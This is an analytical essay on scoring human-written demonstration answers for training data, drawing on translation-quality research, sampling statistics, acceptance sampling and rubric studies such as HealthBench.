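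Reviewers may agree more easily on content errors than on language errors. In Kunilovskaya's first round, the teachers' marks correspond to an F1 of about 0.57 for content errors and 0.47 for language errors. But those teachers had a source text to consult. Reviewers of a factual answer may consult different references or not check the claim at all, so a project should ask them to record what they checked and where.

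Reviewers will probably disagree most about missing content. Even when they could see the original, translation reviewers reached an F1 of only 0.20 to 0.36 for omissions. Reviewers of a demonstration usually have no original, but they could agree on a short list of required points before anyone reads the answer, so that they are at least looking for the same things.

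## Can one demonstration be scored, or only a batch?

Penalty points per 1,000 words make most sense for samples of hundreds or thousands of words, but many demonstrations are shorter than a page. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* describes 10,000 prompts and answers written by people. The training file averages about 1,740 bytes per item and stores each prompt twice, so the average answer is probably under 250 words.

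Lommel and colleagues say that a sample of under about 250 words needs statistical quality control, the methods factories use to judge a large lot from a few items. They make an exception if the sample is the whole text. The 250-word limit is approximate, since they also give figures of 300 and 500 words. They also say that a rating needs more than 200 sentences, or 3,400 words, to have low variability.

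A reviewer normally reads a whole demonstration, so the exception applies, but only to the decision about that one answer. Deciding whether to trust its writer, or to accept the batch it came in, means drawing conclusions about answers nobody has checked.

### Where the sample sizes come from

The 200-sentence figure comes from Gladkoff, Sorokina and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Translation Quality Evaluation (TQE)*. They assume that every sentence has the same chance of containing an error, independently of the others. If p is the share of sentences with an error and n is the number of sentences checked, the 95% confidence interval is:

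p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Their main example is a very good translation with one error per page of 15 sentences, so p is about 0.07:

| Amount checked | 95% interval for errors per sentence |
|---|---|
| 1 sentence | 0 to 0.57 |
| 1 page | 0 to 0.19 |
| 10 pages | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| 42 pages (625 sentences) | 0.05 to 0.09 |

At 200 sentences, this formula still gives a wide range, about 0.035 to 0.105. The 200-sentence minimum comes instead from a simulation of post-editing distance, which measures how much an editor changes a translation. The minimum is therefore a rough guide for average quality and doesn't ensure precise error counts.

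Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, advise against this kind of interval because it performs poorly when errors are rare. If a reviewer finds no errors, p and the margin are both 0, so checking a single clean sentence would be enough to prove the translation perfect. They recommend exact intervals instead. For one faulty sentence in 15, the exact interval runs from about 0.2% to 32%.

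For small jobs, Gladkoff and colleagues multiply the margin of error by √((N − n) ÷ (N − 1)), where N is the number of sentences in the whole job and n is the number checked. In their example, a reviewer checks 400 words of a 1,000-word job and finds two minor errors, which gives an interval of 0 to 0.173 errors per sentence. If the reviewer reads everything, n equals N and the margin for that job is zero, provided the reviewer is reliable. Any remaining uncertainty is about the supplier's work in general.

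### Accepting one answer

When a reviewer has read a whole demonstration, the only uncertainty left in its score comes from the reviewer. Lommel and colleagues call ATA's certification exam, which uses passages of about 250 words, the shortest credible measurement they know of, and say that its two graders and two passages reduce uncertainty. A second grader can catch errors that the first one missed, while a second passage shows more of what the candidate can do. Deciding on a single demonstration doesn't require knowing what else its writer can do, so a project needs only a second reviewer.

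If each reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing a serious error, independently of the others, at least one of two reviewers will catch it 75% of the time, and at least one of three 88% of the time. Reviewers with the same gaps in their knowledge will do worse.

### Trusting one writer

Suppose a reviewer checks 20 randomly chosen answers by one writer and finds no major errors. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, deal with the same problem in small medical trials where no patient suffers a side effect. If the true share of faulty answers is p, the chance that all n answers are clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

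upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 clean answers, the bound is 13.9%, so the writer could still be making a major error in about one answer out of seven. Lowering the bound to 2% takes 149 clean answers. For samples of more than 30, the bound is approximately 3 ÷ n, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls the rule of three. The same guidance recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for the side effects.

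Reviewers who miss errors make a clean record less informative. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, which concerns testing for a parasitic disease, gives a formula for the number of positive results to expect from an imperfect test:

expected positives = N × [a + (b − a) × p]

Here N is the number tested, b is the share of true cases that the test detects, and a is the share of healthy subjects it wrongly flags. If reviewers never raise false alarms, a is 0 and they flag a share of b × p. The upper bound on p is then the earlier bound divided by b:

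| Clean answers | Upper bound if reviewers catch every faulty answer | Upper bound if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 149 | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Catching only half is a realistic assumption, given how often translation reviewers miss errors inserted on purpose. Veterinary researchers face the same problem. *Use of a voluntary testing program to study the spatial epidemiology of Johne's disease*, a study of Minnesota dairy herds, relied on a test that detects 52% of infected cows. The researchers excluded herds that had no positive results but had tested too few cows to show that they were free of disease. A project should likewise treat a writer as unproven if reviewers have found no errors but have checked only a few demonstrations.

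Twenty answers of 170 words each total 3,400 words, which reaches Lommel and colleagues' threshold for a stable rating. They can therefore give a usable average score, based mostly on common minor errors, but they provide very little information about how often the writer makes a major one.

### Accepting a batch

A buyer who can't read 10,000 demonstrations can use acceptance sampling. The US military first applied it to bullets in the Second World War, because testing a bullet uses it up. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US standards institute NIST, stresses that the method is for deciding whether to accept a batch, not for estimating its quality.

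In the simplest plan, the buyer draws n items at random and rejects the batch if more than c of them are faulty. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* defines the producer's risk as the chance that the buyer rejects a batch of acceptable quality, and the consumer's risk as the chance that the buyer accepts one of unacceptable quality.

Suppose that an answer is faulty if it contains a major error, and that the buyer considers 1% faulty answers acceptable and 5% unacceptable. For a large batch, two possible plans give these chances of acceptance:

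| True share of faulty answers | Check 20, allow none | Check 100, allow two | Check 100, allow two, but reviewers catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 92% | 99% |
| 2% | 67% | 68% | 92% |
| 5% | 36% | 12% | 54% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.2% | 12% |

The smaller plan rejects 18% of acceptable batches, compared with 8% for the larger plan, and accepts 36% of unacceptable ones, compared with 12%. But if reviewers catch only half of the faulty answers, even the larger plan accepts most unacceptable batches.

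False alarms hurt the writers instead. If reviewers wrongly find a major error in 2% of sound answers, the larger plan will reject a perfect batch about 32% of the time. A second reviewer should therefore confirm each major error before it counts against the batch, although this won't catch errors the first reviewer missed.

Few builders of language datasets seem to use any such method. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that only 18% of papers whose datasets involved human annotation reported an error rate. Measuring an error rate precisely requires a large sample. Klie and colleagues calculate that if 5% of items are faulty, a sample of 100 gives a margin of error of plus or minus 4 percentage points, and doubling the sample only narrows it to 2.75 points.

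Klie and colleagues calculate that acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer checks for similar guarantees. The largest savings come from checking items one at a time and stopping once the result is clear. They simulated acceptance sampling on two existing datasets, using plans meant to accept 2% errors and reject 5%. The plans rejected almost every sample from a dataset with 6.4% faulty sentences and accepted most samples from one with 2.0%. They have not tested the method in a live annotation project.

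A project also has to decide what to do with a rejected batch, since ISO's translation standard covers sampling but not corrective action. Reading a demonstration doesn't destroy it, so reviewers can read the whole rejected batch and correct the faults, a common procedure that NIST describes. With the larger plan and batches of 1,000 answers, they would read on average fewer than 200 answers per batch if 1% were faulty and about 900 if 5% were, so most of the reviewing would go to the batches with more faults.

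Inspection can also depend on past results. SQC Online describes a standard that starts with normal inspection, requires larger samples after a run of poor batches and makes acceptance easier after a run of good ones. A project could adjust its checks for each writer in the same way, and return to normal checks when a trusted writer makes a major error.

### When errors cluster

The usual calculations assume that errors are independent, but Lommel and colleagues admit that errors in texts are not. One writer may repeat the same mistake, and every writer may make mistakes on the same difficult topic.

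Suppose 50 writers each supply 20 answers, and one writer makes a major error in every answer, so 2% of the batch is faulty. A reviewer who draws 100 answers at random from the whole batch has a 12% chance of drawing none of the faulty ones. If the reviewer instead reads all the work of five randomly chosen writers, which is also 100 answers, the chance is 90%.

Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a formula for the information lost when items come in groups, such as cows from the same herd:

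design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

In this formula, b is the number of items from each group, and ρ measures how alike items in a group are, from 0 to 1. With 20 answers from each of five writers and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, so the 100 answers carry about as much information as 21 independent ones. If all of them are clean, the upper bound on the share of faulty answers is roughly 13%, compared with 3% for 100 independent answers. The 0.2 is illustrative, and a project would have to estimate ρ from its own reviews.

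A random sample from a finished batch is a sound basis for judging that batch, even if the errors cluster. It does not justify a prediction about the next batch, which may have different writers or topics. Errors can also be concentrated in one topic when the overall error rate is low. The faulty 2% could include every answer about drug doses, so a project should sample important topics separately. It should also assess each writer by topic, since 149 clean answers about cooking are weak evidence that someone can write about tenancy law.

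Projects should also count faulty answers rather than faulty sentences. A writer who misunderstands a prompt may get every sentence wrong, so the sentences in one answer are not independent evidence. In a dataset of labelled names, Klie and colleagues similarly counted a whole sentence as faulty if any label in it was wrong.

### What a score can support at each scale

| Evidence | Defensible use | What it can't support |
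|---|---|---|
| One answer, read in full | Returning it for named corrections, or rejecting it for a confirmed major error | Ranking it above another answer by a point or two, or judging its writer |
| About 20 answers by one writer | Feedback on recurring errors, and closer checks if there are several major ones | A claim that the writer rarely makes major errors |
| 150 or more clean answers by one writer, chosen at random | Fewer routine checks on similar work | Fewer checks on unfamiliar topics |
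| A random sample from a batch, with the limits set in advance | Accepting the batch or reading all of it | A guarantee about any unread answer, writer or topic |

Sampling is a poor way to rule out rare critical errors. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 1,000 contains a critical error, a project would have to check 2,995 answers and find none, even with perfect reviewers. Reviewers should therefore read every answer in which a mistake could seriously harm someone.

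## Does counting errors work better than one overall judgement?

Marking errors takes longer than giving an overall judgement, but it gives the writer something specific to correct or dispute. After 50 answers, a project team can also see from the accumulated marks that one writer keeps getting dates wrong.

An overall judgement is quick, and it lets the reviewer weigh a fault against everything else in the text. *Reliability and Validity of a Scale-based Assessment for Translation Tests* (Lai, 2011) cites the translation scholar Gerard McAlester, who found that a sum of errors often did not match his opinion of a translation.

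Translation teachers use both methods. Waddington (2001), in *Different Methods of Evaluating Student Translations*, surveyed 52 teachers at 20 European and Canadian universities. Nineteen counted errors, 20 gave an overall mark, and 12 combined the two.

### One exam, four methods

Waddington then compared four methods on one exam, in which 64 second-year students in Madrid translated a 330-word newspaper editorial from Spanish into English, a foreign language for them. Five teachers marked all 64 translations with each of three methods, waiting at least a month between methods. The fourth method combined two of these three.

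To judge validity, he collected 17 other facts about each student, including language marks, intelligence test results, self-assessments and marks in other translation exams. A factor analysis, which looks for what overlapping measures have in common, produced one main factor that he identified as translation competence. The methods correlated with it about equally:

| Method | How it works | Correlation with translation competence |
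|---|---|---|
| A | Subtract 1 point for a minor error and 2 for a serious one, and add up to 2 for a good solution | 0.63 |
| B | Subtract 1 point for a language error and 2 to 12 for an error of meaning, depending on how many words it affects | 0.61 |
| C | Give one overall mark from 1 to 10, using descriptions of five levels | 0.58 |
| D | Combine B (70%) and C (30%) | 0.62 |

Waddington concluded that all four methods were equally valid. The differences in the table could easily be due to chance, but 64 students are too few to show that the methods are equal. The data are also consistent with a true advantage of about 0.15 for method A over method C.

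The design may also have favoured the overall mark. The correlations use the average of five teachers' marks, which removes much of the noise in any one teacher's opinion. A demonstration project usually has one reviewer per answer, so its marks would keep all of that noise. On the other hand, the faculty had used method A widely for years, so some of the course marks among the 17 criteria probably came from it, which would favour method A.

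Waddington suggests that the methods did equally well because he prepared them carefully. He trained the teachers in each method and gave them seven sample translations to illustrate the overall marks from 3 to 9. The result therefore doesn't show that an untrained reviewer's impression is as good as an error count.

His test is also more about students than texts. If a good student translated badly that day, a method that graded the translation correctly would look less valid, because its mark would not match the student's record.

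### Error marks and sentence ratings in Taiwan

Lai compared grading methods for a national translation exam that Taiwan's Ministry of Education first held in December 2007. More than 750 people took it, and 20 graders needed over two weeks to mark their papers. With so many graders, agreement between them was a practical concern.

For the comparison, experienced teachers and professional translators graded 30 short papers in each direction between English and Chinese. One group subtracted 2 to 8 points for each misunderstanding and 1 point for each language error. Another group rated every sentence from 1 to 5 for accuracy and again for readability. After hearing the graders' comments, Lai changed the scales to six levels for accuracy and four for expression, and had two graders per direction try them. The correlations between pairs of graders were:

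| Method | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Error marking | 0.60 to 0.74 | 0.63 to 0.83 |
| Five-level scales | 0.62 to 0.72 | 0.78 to 0.83 |
| Revised scales | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The ministry adopted the revised scales, which had the highest agreement in both directions, but the evidence for them is thin. Each of their figures comes from one pair of graders and 30 papers, so the true value behind the 0.79 could plausibly be from about 0.6 to 0.9. Different people also used each method, and some pairs of graders may have agreed more because they were more alike.

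The scales are not really an overall judgement either, because graders rated each sentence separately and the accuracy levels depend partly on the number of errors. For example, a sentence gets 3 out of 6 if it has one major mistranslation or more than three minor ones. The study therefore compares two kinds of analytic scoring, and suggests that graders can do without exact penalty points.

The graders' main complaint about the five-level scales was that a beautifully written sentence with completely the wrong meaning got 6 points out of 10, with 1 for accuracy and 5 for readability. Some argued that there was no point in rating the style of such a sentence. The revised scales still give it 5 out of 10. Adding ratings together therefore has the same weakness as a single penalty total, for demonstrations as well as translations, because good style can make up for false content.

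### Scoring only the passages that separate good translators from weak ones

Eyckmans and Anckaert (2017), in *Item-based assessment of translation competence*, defend a method that needs neither severity levels nor an overall mark. It borrows from language testing, where test designers try out questions beforehand and keep the ones that distinguish strong candidates from weak ones. The method works as follows:

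1. A large group of trainees, from beginners to advanced, translates the same text.
2. Two graders list every passage that any trainee translated unacceptably or doubtfully.
3. For each passage, they record whether each trainee got it right or wrong.
4. They calculate how closely success on that passage correlates with success on all the others, and keep it if the correlation is above 0.3.
5. A candidate's score is the number of these passages that he or she translated acceptably.

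Eyckmans and Anckaert applied this to 113 Belgian students' translations of a 346-word Dutch text into French. The graders listed 170 passages, and 77 survived. The resulting test had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.958. (This alpha, unlike Krippendorff's, measures how consistently the items in a test rank the people who take it.)

They also tested a shortcut in which an expert picks ten passages in advance. Seven experienced graders chose 38 different passages in total, and no passage appeared on all seven lists. Only one to four of the ten passages on each list passed the 0.3 test. The best list, with four passages that passed, had an alpha of 0.558.

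Most of that gap comes from the number of passages. By the standard formula for how reliability grows with test length, 77 passages as good as that expert's four would have an alpha of about 0.96. The experts' surviving passages were therefore individually about as useful as the others, but there were far too few. The 0.958 is also somewhat inflated, because the same students were used both to choose the passages and to test them.

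This method can't grade ordinary demonstrations. It takes many writers attempting the same passage to show whether that passage separates good writers from weak ones, and a demonstration project usually buys one answer per prompt. Even if 100 people answered the same open-ended prompt, their answers would share few passages to compare.

The method also discards errors that everyone makes, because they don't help to rank candidates. In a demonstration project, these errors may be the most important to catch, since a model trained on the same mistake in every relevant answer is likely to learn it.

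But it could work well for hiring. If several hundred applicants answered the same prompts, the project could use necessary facts and common misconceptions as the items and keep those that distinguished the stronger applicants.

### Better method or better reviewers?

Machine translation researchers started marking errors partly because overall ratings did not seem to work well. In 2020, WMT ranked systems by overall scores from crowd workers or from a mixture of researchers and translators. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation*, published that year, identified the choice of raters as one of three possible weaknesses in claims that machines had matched human translators.

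Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in WMT's 2020 translations, and the resulting ranking was very different from the one WMT's raters had produced. One of the German versions was a human translation that linguists had paraphrased as heavily as they could. WMT's raters had put it last of ten, but the professionals put it third, ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check.

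This comparison changed both the method and the people. Fortunately, the researchers also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals give overall ratings on the same scale from 0 to 6. The published rankings make it possible to count how many pairs of versions each group put in the opposite order from the professional error markers:

| Ratings | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
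| WMT's original overall scores | 16 of 45 pairs | 18 of 36 pairs |
| Crowd workers, overall rating | 4 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Professionals, overall rating | 1 of 45 | 0 of 45, with one tie |

Professionals who gave only an overall judgement produced almost the same ranking as professionals who marked every error. Most of the change in the rankings therefore seems to come from using professionals instead of crowd workers. Their expertise may not explain all of it, because three professionals rated each passage, compared with one crowd worker, and some of the improvement may come from averaging.

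Freitag and colleagues accept that professional overall ratings are good enough for a competition like WMT, but argue that error marking is necessary to separate systems of similar quality. Their example is a pair of Chinese–English systems whose average scores differ by only 0.04 on the overall scale but by 0.29 in error points. However, the two scales have different ranges. As a share of the distance between the best and worst versions, the gap is 12% in error points and 9% on the overall scale, so error marking has only a small advantage.

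The two professional methods agreed much less on individual passages, with a correlation of about 0.5. Agreement at this level matters more for demonstrations, because a project has to decide about each answer. There was no independent standard, so the correlation can't show which method was right when they differed.

Later studies also found large differences between reviewers. Kocmi and colleagues hired professionals with MQM experience to mark translations that another MQM group had already marked. The new group found 0.53 errors per passage, compared with the earlier group's 3.37.

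*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* allows a direct comparison, because its reviewers both marked errors and gave scores. The table shows how many statistically distinct groups each kind of score could find among the same eight versions:

| Reviewers | Groups found from overall scores | Groups found from marked errors |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's original reviewers | 2 | 4 |
| In-house group | 6 | 5 |
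| Professional translators | 7 | 8 |

The choice of reviewers made more difference than the choice of score, but the two kinds of score did not always rank the same version first. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, the human translation came first on the professional translators' overall scores but third on their error totals. The translators had rated it more fluent than any machine version but less accurate than the best two, and fluency and accuracy counted equally in the overall score.

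Song and colleagues had the same professionals assess translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in pairs of translations, and choosing the better of two without marking errors. All three methods gave the same winner in all five Chinese–English comparisons and in four of the five English–German ones. In the remaining English–German comparison, the preference for the other system was not statistically significant.

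Choosing the better translation without marking errors cost about a third less than ordinary error marking, and agreement between reviewers was about as low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24 in both language pairs. But reviewers judged the two translations equal more often, in 16% to 19% of cases compared with about 7% for error marking. Some of those ties may have hidden small differences, though Song and colleagues note that error counts can create false differences when a reviewer marks a mistake in one translation and overlooks the same mistake in the other.

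### Does a good score need error types?

The best test of whether reviewers need to classify errors is Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which they only mark errors and then give an overall score. Kocmi and colleagues compared ESA with an existing MQM ranking of 13 English–German versions. ESA put 74 of the 78 possible pairs in the same order as that ranking. A new round of MQM also matched it on 74 pairs, even though using MQM as the standard should have favoured MQM.

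The research version of MQM gives nearly all error types the same weight. Sorting errors into mistranslation, grammar and so on therefore has little effect on the total and is unlikely to change the ranking much, unless it makes reviewers read more carefully.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of error types, because ESA both removes them and adds an overall score. When Kocmi and colleagues calculated scores from the ESA marks alone, the ranking was less accurate than with either the overall scores or the new MQM marks. That might mean error types help, but the MQM reviewers were specialists, while the ESA reviewers were bilingual speakers and translators. The study covered only one language pair.

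On deliberately damaged translations, ESA reviewers marked the damage only 56% of the time, compared with 76% for MQM reviewers. Yet ESA reviewers scored the damaged version below the original 86% of the time, compared with 78% for MQM reviewers, so they seem to have often noticed damage without marking it. A reviewer who missed the damage would still score the damaged version lower about half the time by chance. Allowing for this, ESA reviewers probably noticed about 72% of the damage, close to the 76% that MQM reviewers marked.

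Error types are more useful for feedback than for scoring, but only if reviewers assign them consistently. When Kocmi and colleagues compared the errors marked by two MQM groups, about 50% overlapped, and only 24% both overlapped and had the same type. Even when two reviewers found the same error, they classified it differently about half the time. A single error type is therefore weak evidence of what a writer got wrong. Feedback should rely on the marked words and a short explanation, and broad error types should be used only to describe patterns across many answers.

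ESA, now WMT's usual method, has proved practical on a large scale. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports that professional translators used it on nearly 50,000 translations for the 2024 competition. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project covering 1,600 languages, chose a scale of similarity in meaning instead of error marks, because the scale was well documented and came with a method for calibrating reviewers. Its reviewers had to ignore style, which would be a serious omission in grading demonstrations.

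Better instructions can also make overall scores more consistent. In their work on contrastive ESA, Zouhar and colleagues compared ordinary ESA with a version that had a fuller tutorial, clearer guidelines and a description for each range of scores. Reviewers saw one translation at a time in both versions. With the better instructions, the average difference between two reviewers' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points out of 100, but the time per passage rose from 151 to 167 seconds.

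### Using both on demonstrations

The student experiments apply most directly to hiring because they mainly tested whether a mark reflected the translator's ability. They used one short text in each direction. The machine translation studies are much larger, but most of their results are averages over hundreds of passages. Neither kind of study shows which method leads to better decisions about a single answer, and in all of them the reviewers could compare the translation with a source text or a reference translation. An overall judgement may be less dependable without either, since experts often disagreed about which of two long answers in HaluQuestQA was better.

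A sensible starting point is to have reviewers mark errors first, then give an overall score by comparing the answer with written descriptions and graded examples. Scoring adds little work because they will already have read the answer closely.

The project then needs a rule for combining overall scores and marked errors. *Pterodactyl* (2026), which describes an automatic evaluation system, counts a translation as error-free only if it has an overall score of at least 85 and no marked errors. A demonstration project could similarly require an acceptable overall score and no major errors, so that good style could not make up for a false statement. If an answer had a low score but no marked errors, a second reviewer would have to identify the problem or let the answer pass, because a score alone doesn't show the writer what to correct.

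A project could test whether marking errors is worth the extra time by randomly assigning reviewers to mark errors or to give only an overall score for the same few hundred answers. A separate panel of experts, with plenty of time and access to references, would decide which answers deserved to pass. The project should compare the two methods' accuracy for equal reviewing time, because two or three quick judgements might take as long as one careful error count and could be more accurate.

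## What does an error count miss in an open-ended answer?

A translator's source text already contains the ideas, the examples and their order, so a translation without errors is usually useful. The writer of a demonstration has to supply all of these, which means an open-ended answer can be free of errors and still be poor. Most objections to counting errors have good replies, but these tend to rely on something besides the count, such as a list of necessary points or a separate judgement of helpfulness.

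### Useless answers and missing content

Suppose someone asks how to stop condensation on a bedroom window. An answer could correctly explain that water vapour condenses on cold surfaces without suggesting a remedy. A reviewer can mark this answer as incomplete, because the prompt asked for one. A weak answer such as "Improve the ventilation" is harder to handle, because it does answer the question but hardly helps. A reviewer who marks it as incomplete is making an overall judgement and recording it as an error.

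Without a source text, there is also no natural limit to what an answer could have included. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, asked experts to compare pairs of answers. When the question was why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides, the expert preferred an answer that gave hormonal and environmental causes to one that gave a single theory, but noted that both left out genetics. Another expert might have wanted age or illness mentioned.

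If reviewers agree beforehand on a short list of required points, leaving out anything else is not an error, just as a translator can't omit something that the source never contained. But someone has to write a list for every prompt.

### Why cautious writing wins

Penalty points can only lower a score, so an insight or a well-chosen example earns nothing. Suppose a writer explaining inflation considers tracking the price of a loaf of bread over ten years. The example would help most readers, but it has a one-in-ten chance of containing a minor error. If the project counts content errors per answer, including the example lowers the score by 0.1 points on average and can't raise it. A writer paid by the score should leave it out, and the model will learn from safe, abstract explanations.

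Reviewers could award points for good passages, as in one of the methods Waddington tested on student translations. But they should keep those points separate from the error total, because otherwise a good passage could offset a false statement.

Some requirements also conflict. An answer about a medicine's side effects could list all forty from the leaflet or only the three that require seeing a doctor. A strict reviewer could mark the short answer as incomplete and much of the long one as irrelevant. Guidelines can settle many such cases by describing the reader and stating which requirement takes priority, though they can't cover every prompt.

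Errors can also make one another worse. An out-of-date tax threshold does little harm if the answer tells the user to check the current figure, but much more if the answer also wrongly says that the threshold never changes. Reviewers can allow for this by reading the whole answer before they set any severity levels.

### What experts look for in a long answer

People also want different things from an answer, and Xu and colleagues' study gives some idea of how much this matters. They hired 13 experts with relevant degrees in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, technology and history. The experts made 260 judgements on 140 pairs of answers to Reddit questions. Some pairs had two human answers, and others had one human answer and one from a version of GPT-3. For each pair, the expert chose the better answer and wrote a paragraph justifying the choice, which took 15 to 30 minutes.

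The researchers then studied 50 of these explanations, along with 50 by crowd workers from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. They identified nine qualities that people often mentioned, including factuality, completeness, conciseness, specificity and ease of understanding. Experts mentioned factuality 36 times and crowd workers 20 times, but the experts wrote about three times as much, which would have led to more mentions anyway. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' explanations and six of the crowd workers'. Ease of understanding decided the choice most often in both groups, and an error count captures it poorly.

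Four of the fields had more than one expert, so Xu and colleagues could measure agreement on which answer was better. Fleiss' kappa was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history, each based on only about 20 questions. The experts gave different weight to different qualities, so Xu and colleagues don't regard the disagreement as a failure on the experts' part. They conclude that a single overall score "is not meaningful".

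That claim is stronger than their figures support. When several experts judged the same pair of answers, two of them chose the same one about 80% of the time, and the kappas are higher than the agreement of 0.24 that professional translators reached when choosing between two translations. An overall preference between two long answers is noisy but informative.

They recommend judging qualities such as completeness and ease of understanding separately, perhaps by locating and classifying errors. They cite Freitag and colleagues' work on translation as a model. HaluQuestQA later applied this approach to five types of error. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) instead scored answers on nine qualities, mostly with software.

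Differences in taste are therefore a reason to judge errors and preferences separately, but graders can still mark errors. For example, the right length for an explanation of uranium depends on what the reader wanted, but a claim that uranium is rare is true or false regardless.

### Can a fixed list capture quality?

Education researchers have had a similar argument about marking students' work. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) argues that criteria fixed in advance can't capture the quality of complex work such as an essay or a design. A typical marking scheme for written work has 6 to 12 criteria, but he once collected more than 50 from published lists, and even that collection was incomplete. Sooner or later, an essay will be excellent or poor for a reason that isn't in the scheme. The marker can ignore the reason or adjust the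 other marks until the total looks right, and Sadler reports that many do the latter.

He also objects that criteria overlap once markers start using them, and that some qualities are hard to put into words. Adding up marks, he argues, lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. It also leaves out combinations of criteria, and even six criteria form 15 pairs.

Most of Sadler's argument applies only partly to an error typology. Reviewers can mark a false date without a theory of quality, because it is false however good the rest of the answer is. But his argument does undermine the assumption that an answer with few errors must be a good one, and his objection to adding applies directly to penalty points, which are summed.

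Sadler doesn't think the usual forms of overall judgement are good enough either. A marker who has just read several excellent essays may be too harsh on an average one, and standards can drift over a long session. His examples of problems with fixed criteria come from conversations with academics, not from experiments. He also acknowledges that there is no independent way to find an essay's true grade.

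Defenders of marking schemes have criticised this kind of evidence. Panadero and Jonsson's *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (2020) examined 27 publications and found that, with a few exceptions, the evidence for the criticisms was neither direct nor strong. Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. According to *Revitalising rubrics*, a Chartered College summary for teachers, most of the remaining criticisms no longer apply if teachers use the schemes for feedback instead of final grades. But weak evidence of harm doesn't show that a scheme's list of criteria is complete. One outstanding essay with a poor score is enough to show that the list is incomplete, though not how often good essays are marked down.

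An experiment with 24 Swedish teachers gives some support for splitting a large judgement into smaller ones. Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, had 13 teachers grade four pupils' assignments one at a time over a semester and then give final grades. The other 11 received all the work at once and gave only final grades. The first group agreed on 66% of the final grades and the second on 46%. However, the first group judged each assignment as a whole, so the experiment didn't test lists of criteria. Four pupils are also a small basis for a general rule.

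### Checklists for a single prompt

A checklist written for one prompt, which AI researchers usually call a rubric, doesn't have to define quality in general. The best-known collection of rubrics is OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), which tests how well models answer health questions. It has 5,000 conversations, each with a rubric written by physicians.

Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, give an example of the advantage of a prompt-specific list over a general one. A general list might require "all relevant clinical facts", which helps only a grader who already knows them, while a prompt-specific list could require the right dose of paracetamol for someone who weighs 50 kg.

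Each HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the grader decides only whether the answer meets it. Desirable content has positive points and harmful or unwanted content has negative ones. The score is:

score = points for every criterion the answer meets ÷ total of all the positive points

Suppose a checklist has two desirable points worth 8 and 5 and a fault worth −6. An answer that makes both points but also has the fault scores (8 + 5 − 6) ÷ 13, or 54%. Unlike an error count, the checklist gives credit for good content and specifies in advance which omissions matter.

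The best data on how consistently physicians apply such criteria come from *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), which analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Nearly every case, meaning one criterion applied to one answer, had exactly two verdicts, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. About 77% of all verdicts were "met", so two verdicts picked at random would differ about 35% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore just under 0.4, which is low for a yes-or-no question.

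These verdicts also covered only 34 criteria, which HealthBench uses for many conversations, so they show little about agreement on criteria written for a single prompt. A specific criterion, such as the paracetamol dose, may well be easier to agree on.

The quality of the prompt mattered more than how strict or lenient each physician was. Differences between individuals explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the prompt was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% when the medical facts themselves were uncertain and 13.2% when the prompt involved no uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Still, a demonstration project can reduce one source of dispute fairly cheaply by fixing unclear prompts before it pays for answers.

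### Do two checklists reward the same answer?

A checklist is a poor measure of quality if another good checklist for the same prompt would favour a different answer. Skalnes and colleagues tested this on 105 HealthBench prompts. Three language models wrote new checklists, and a fourth made the fewest edits it could to answers so that they either met or failed every point on one checklist. The researchers then scored the edited answers with the other checklist for the same prompt.

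When an answer was made worse so that it failed everything on a model's checklist, it also lost 55% to 70% of the points it had met on the physicians' list. But changing an answer to satisfy a model's checklist hardly improved its score on the physicians' list. Answers changed to satisfy the checklist from Opus 5, the best of the three models, gained 11% of the physicians' points they had been missing. The other two models' checklists led to no significant gain.

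This is probably because checklists overlap on the essentials, which a decent answer already covers, but differ on what else would be desirable. A checklist can therefore help identify a bad demonstration, but it is a weak guide to improving a good one. Skalnes and colleagues compared physicians' lists only with models' lists, so two physicians' lists might match more closely.

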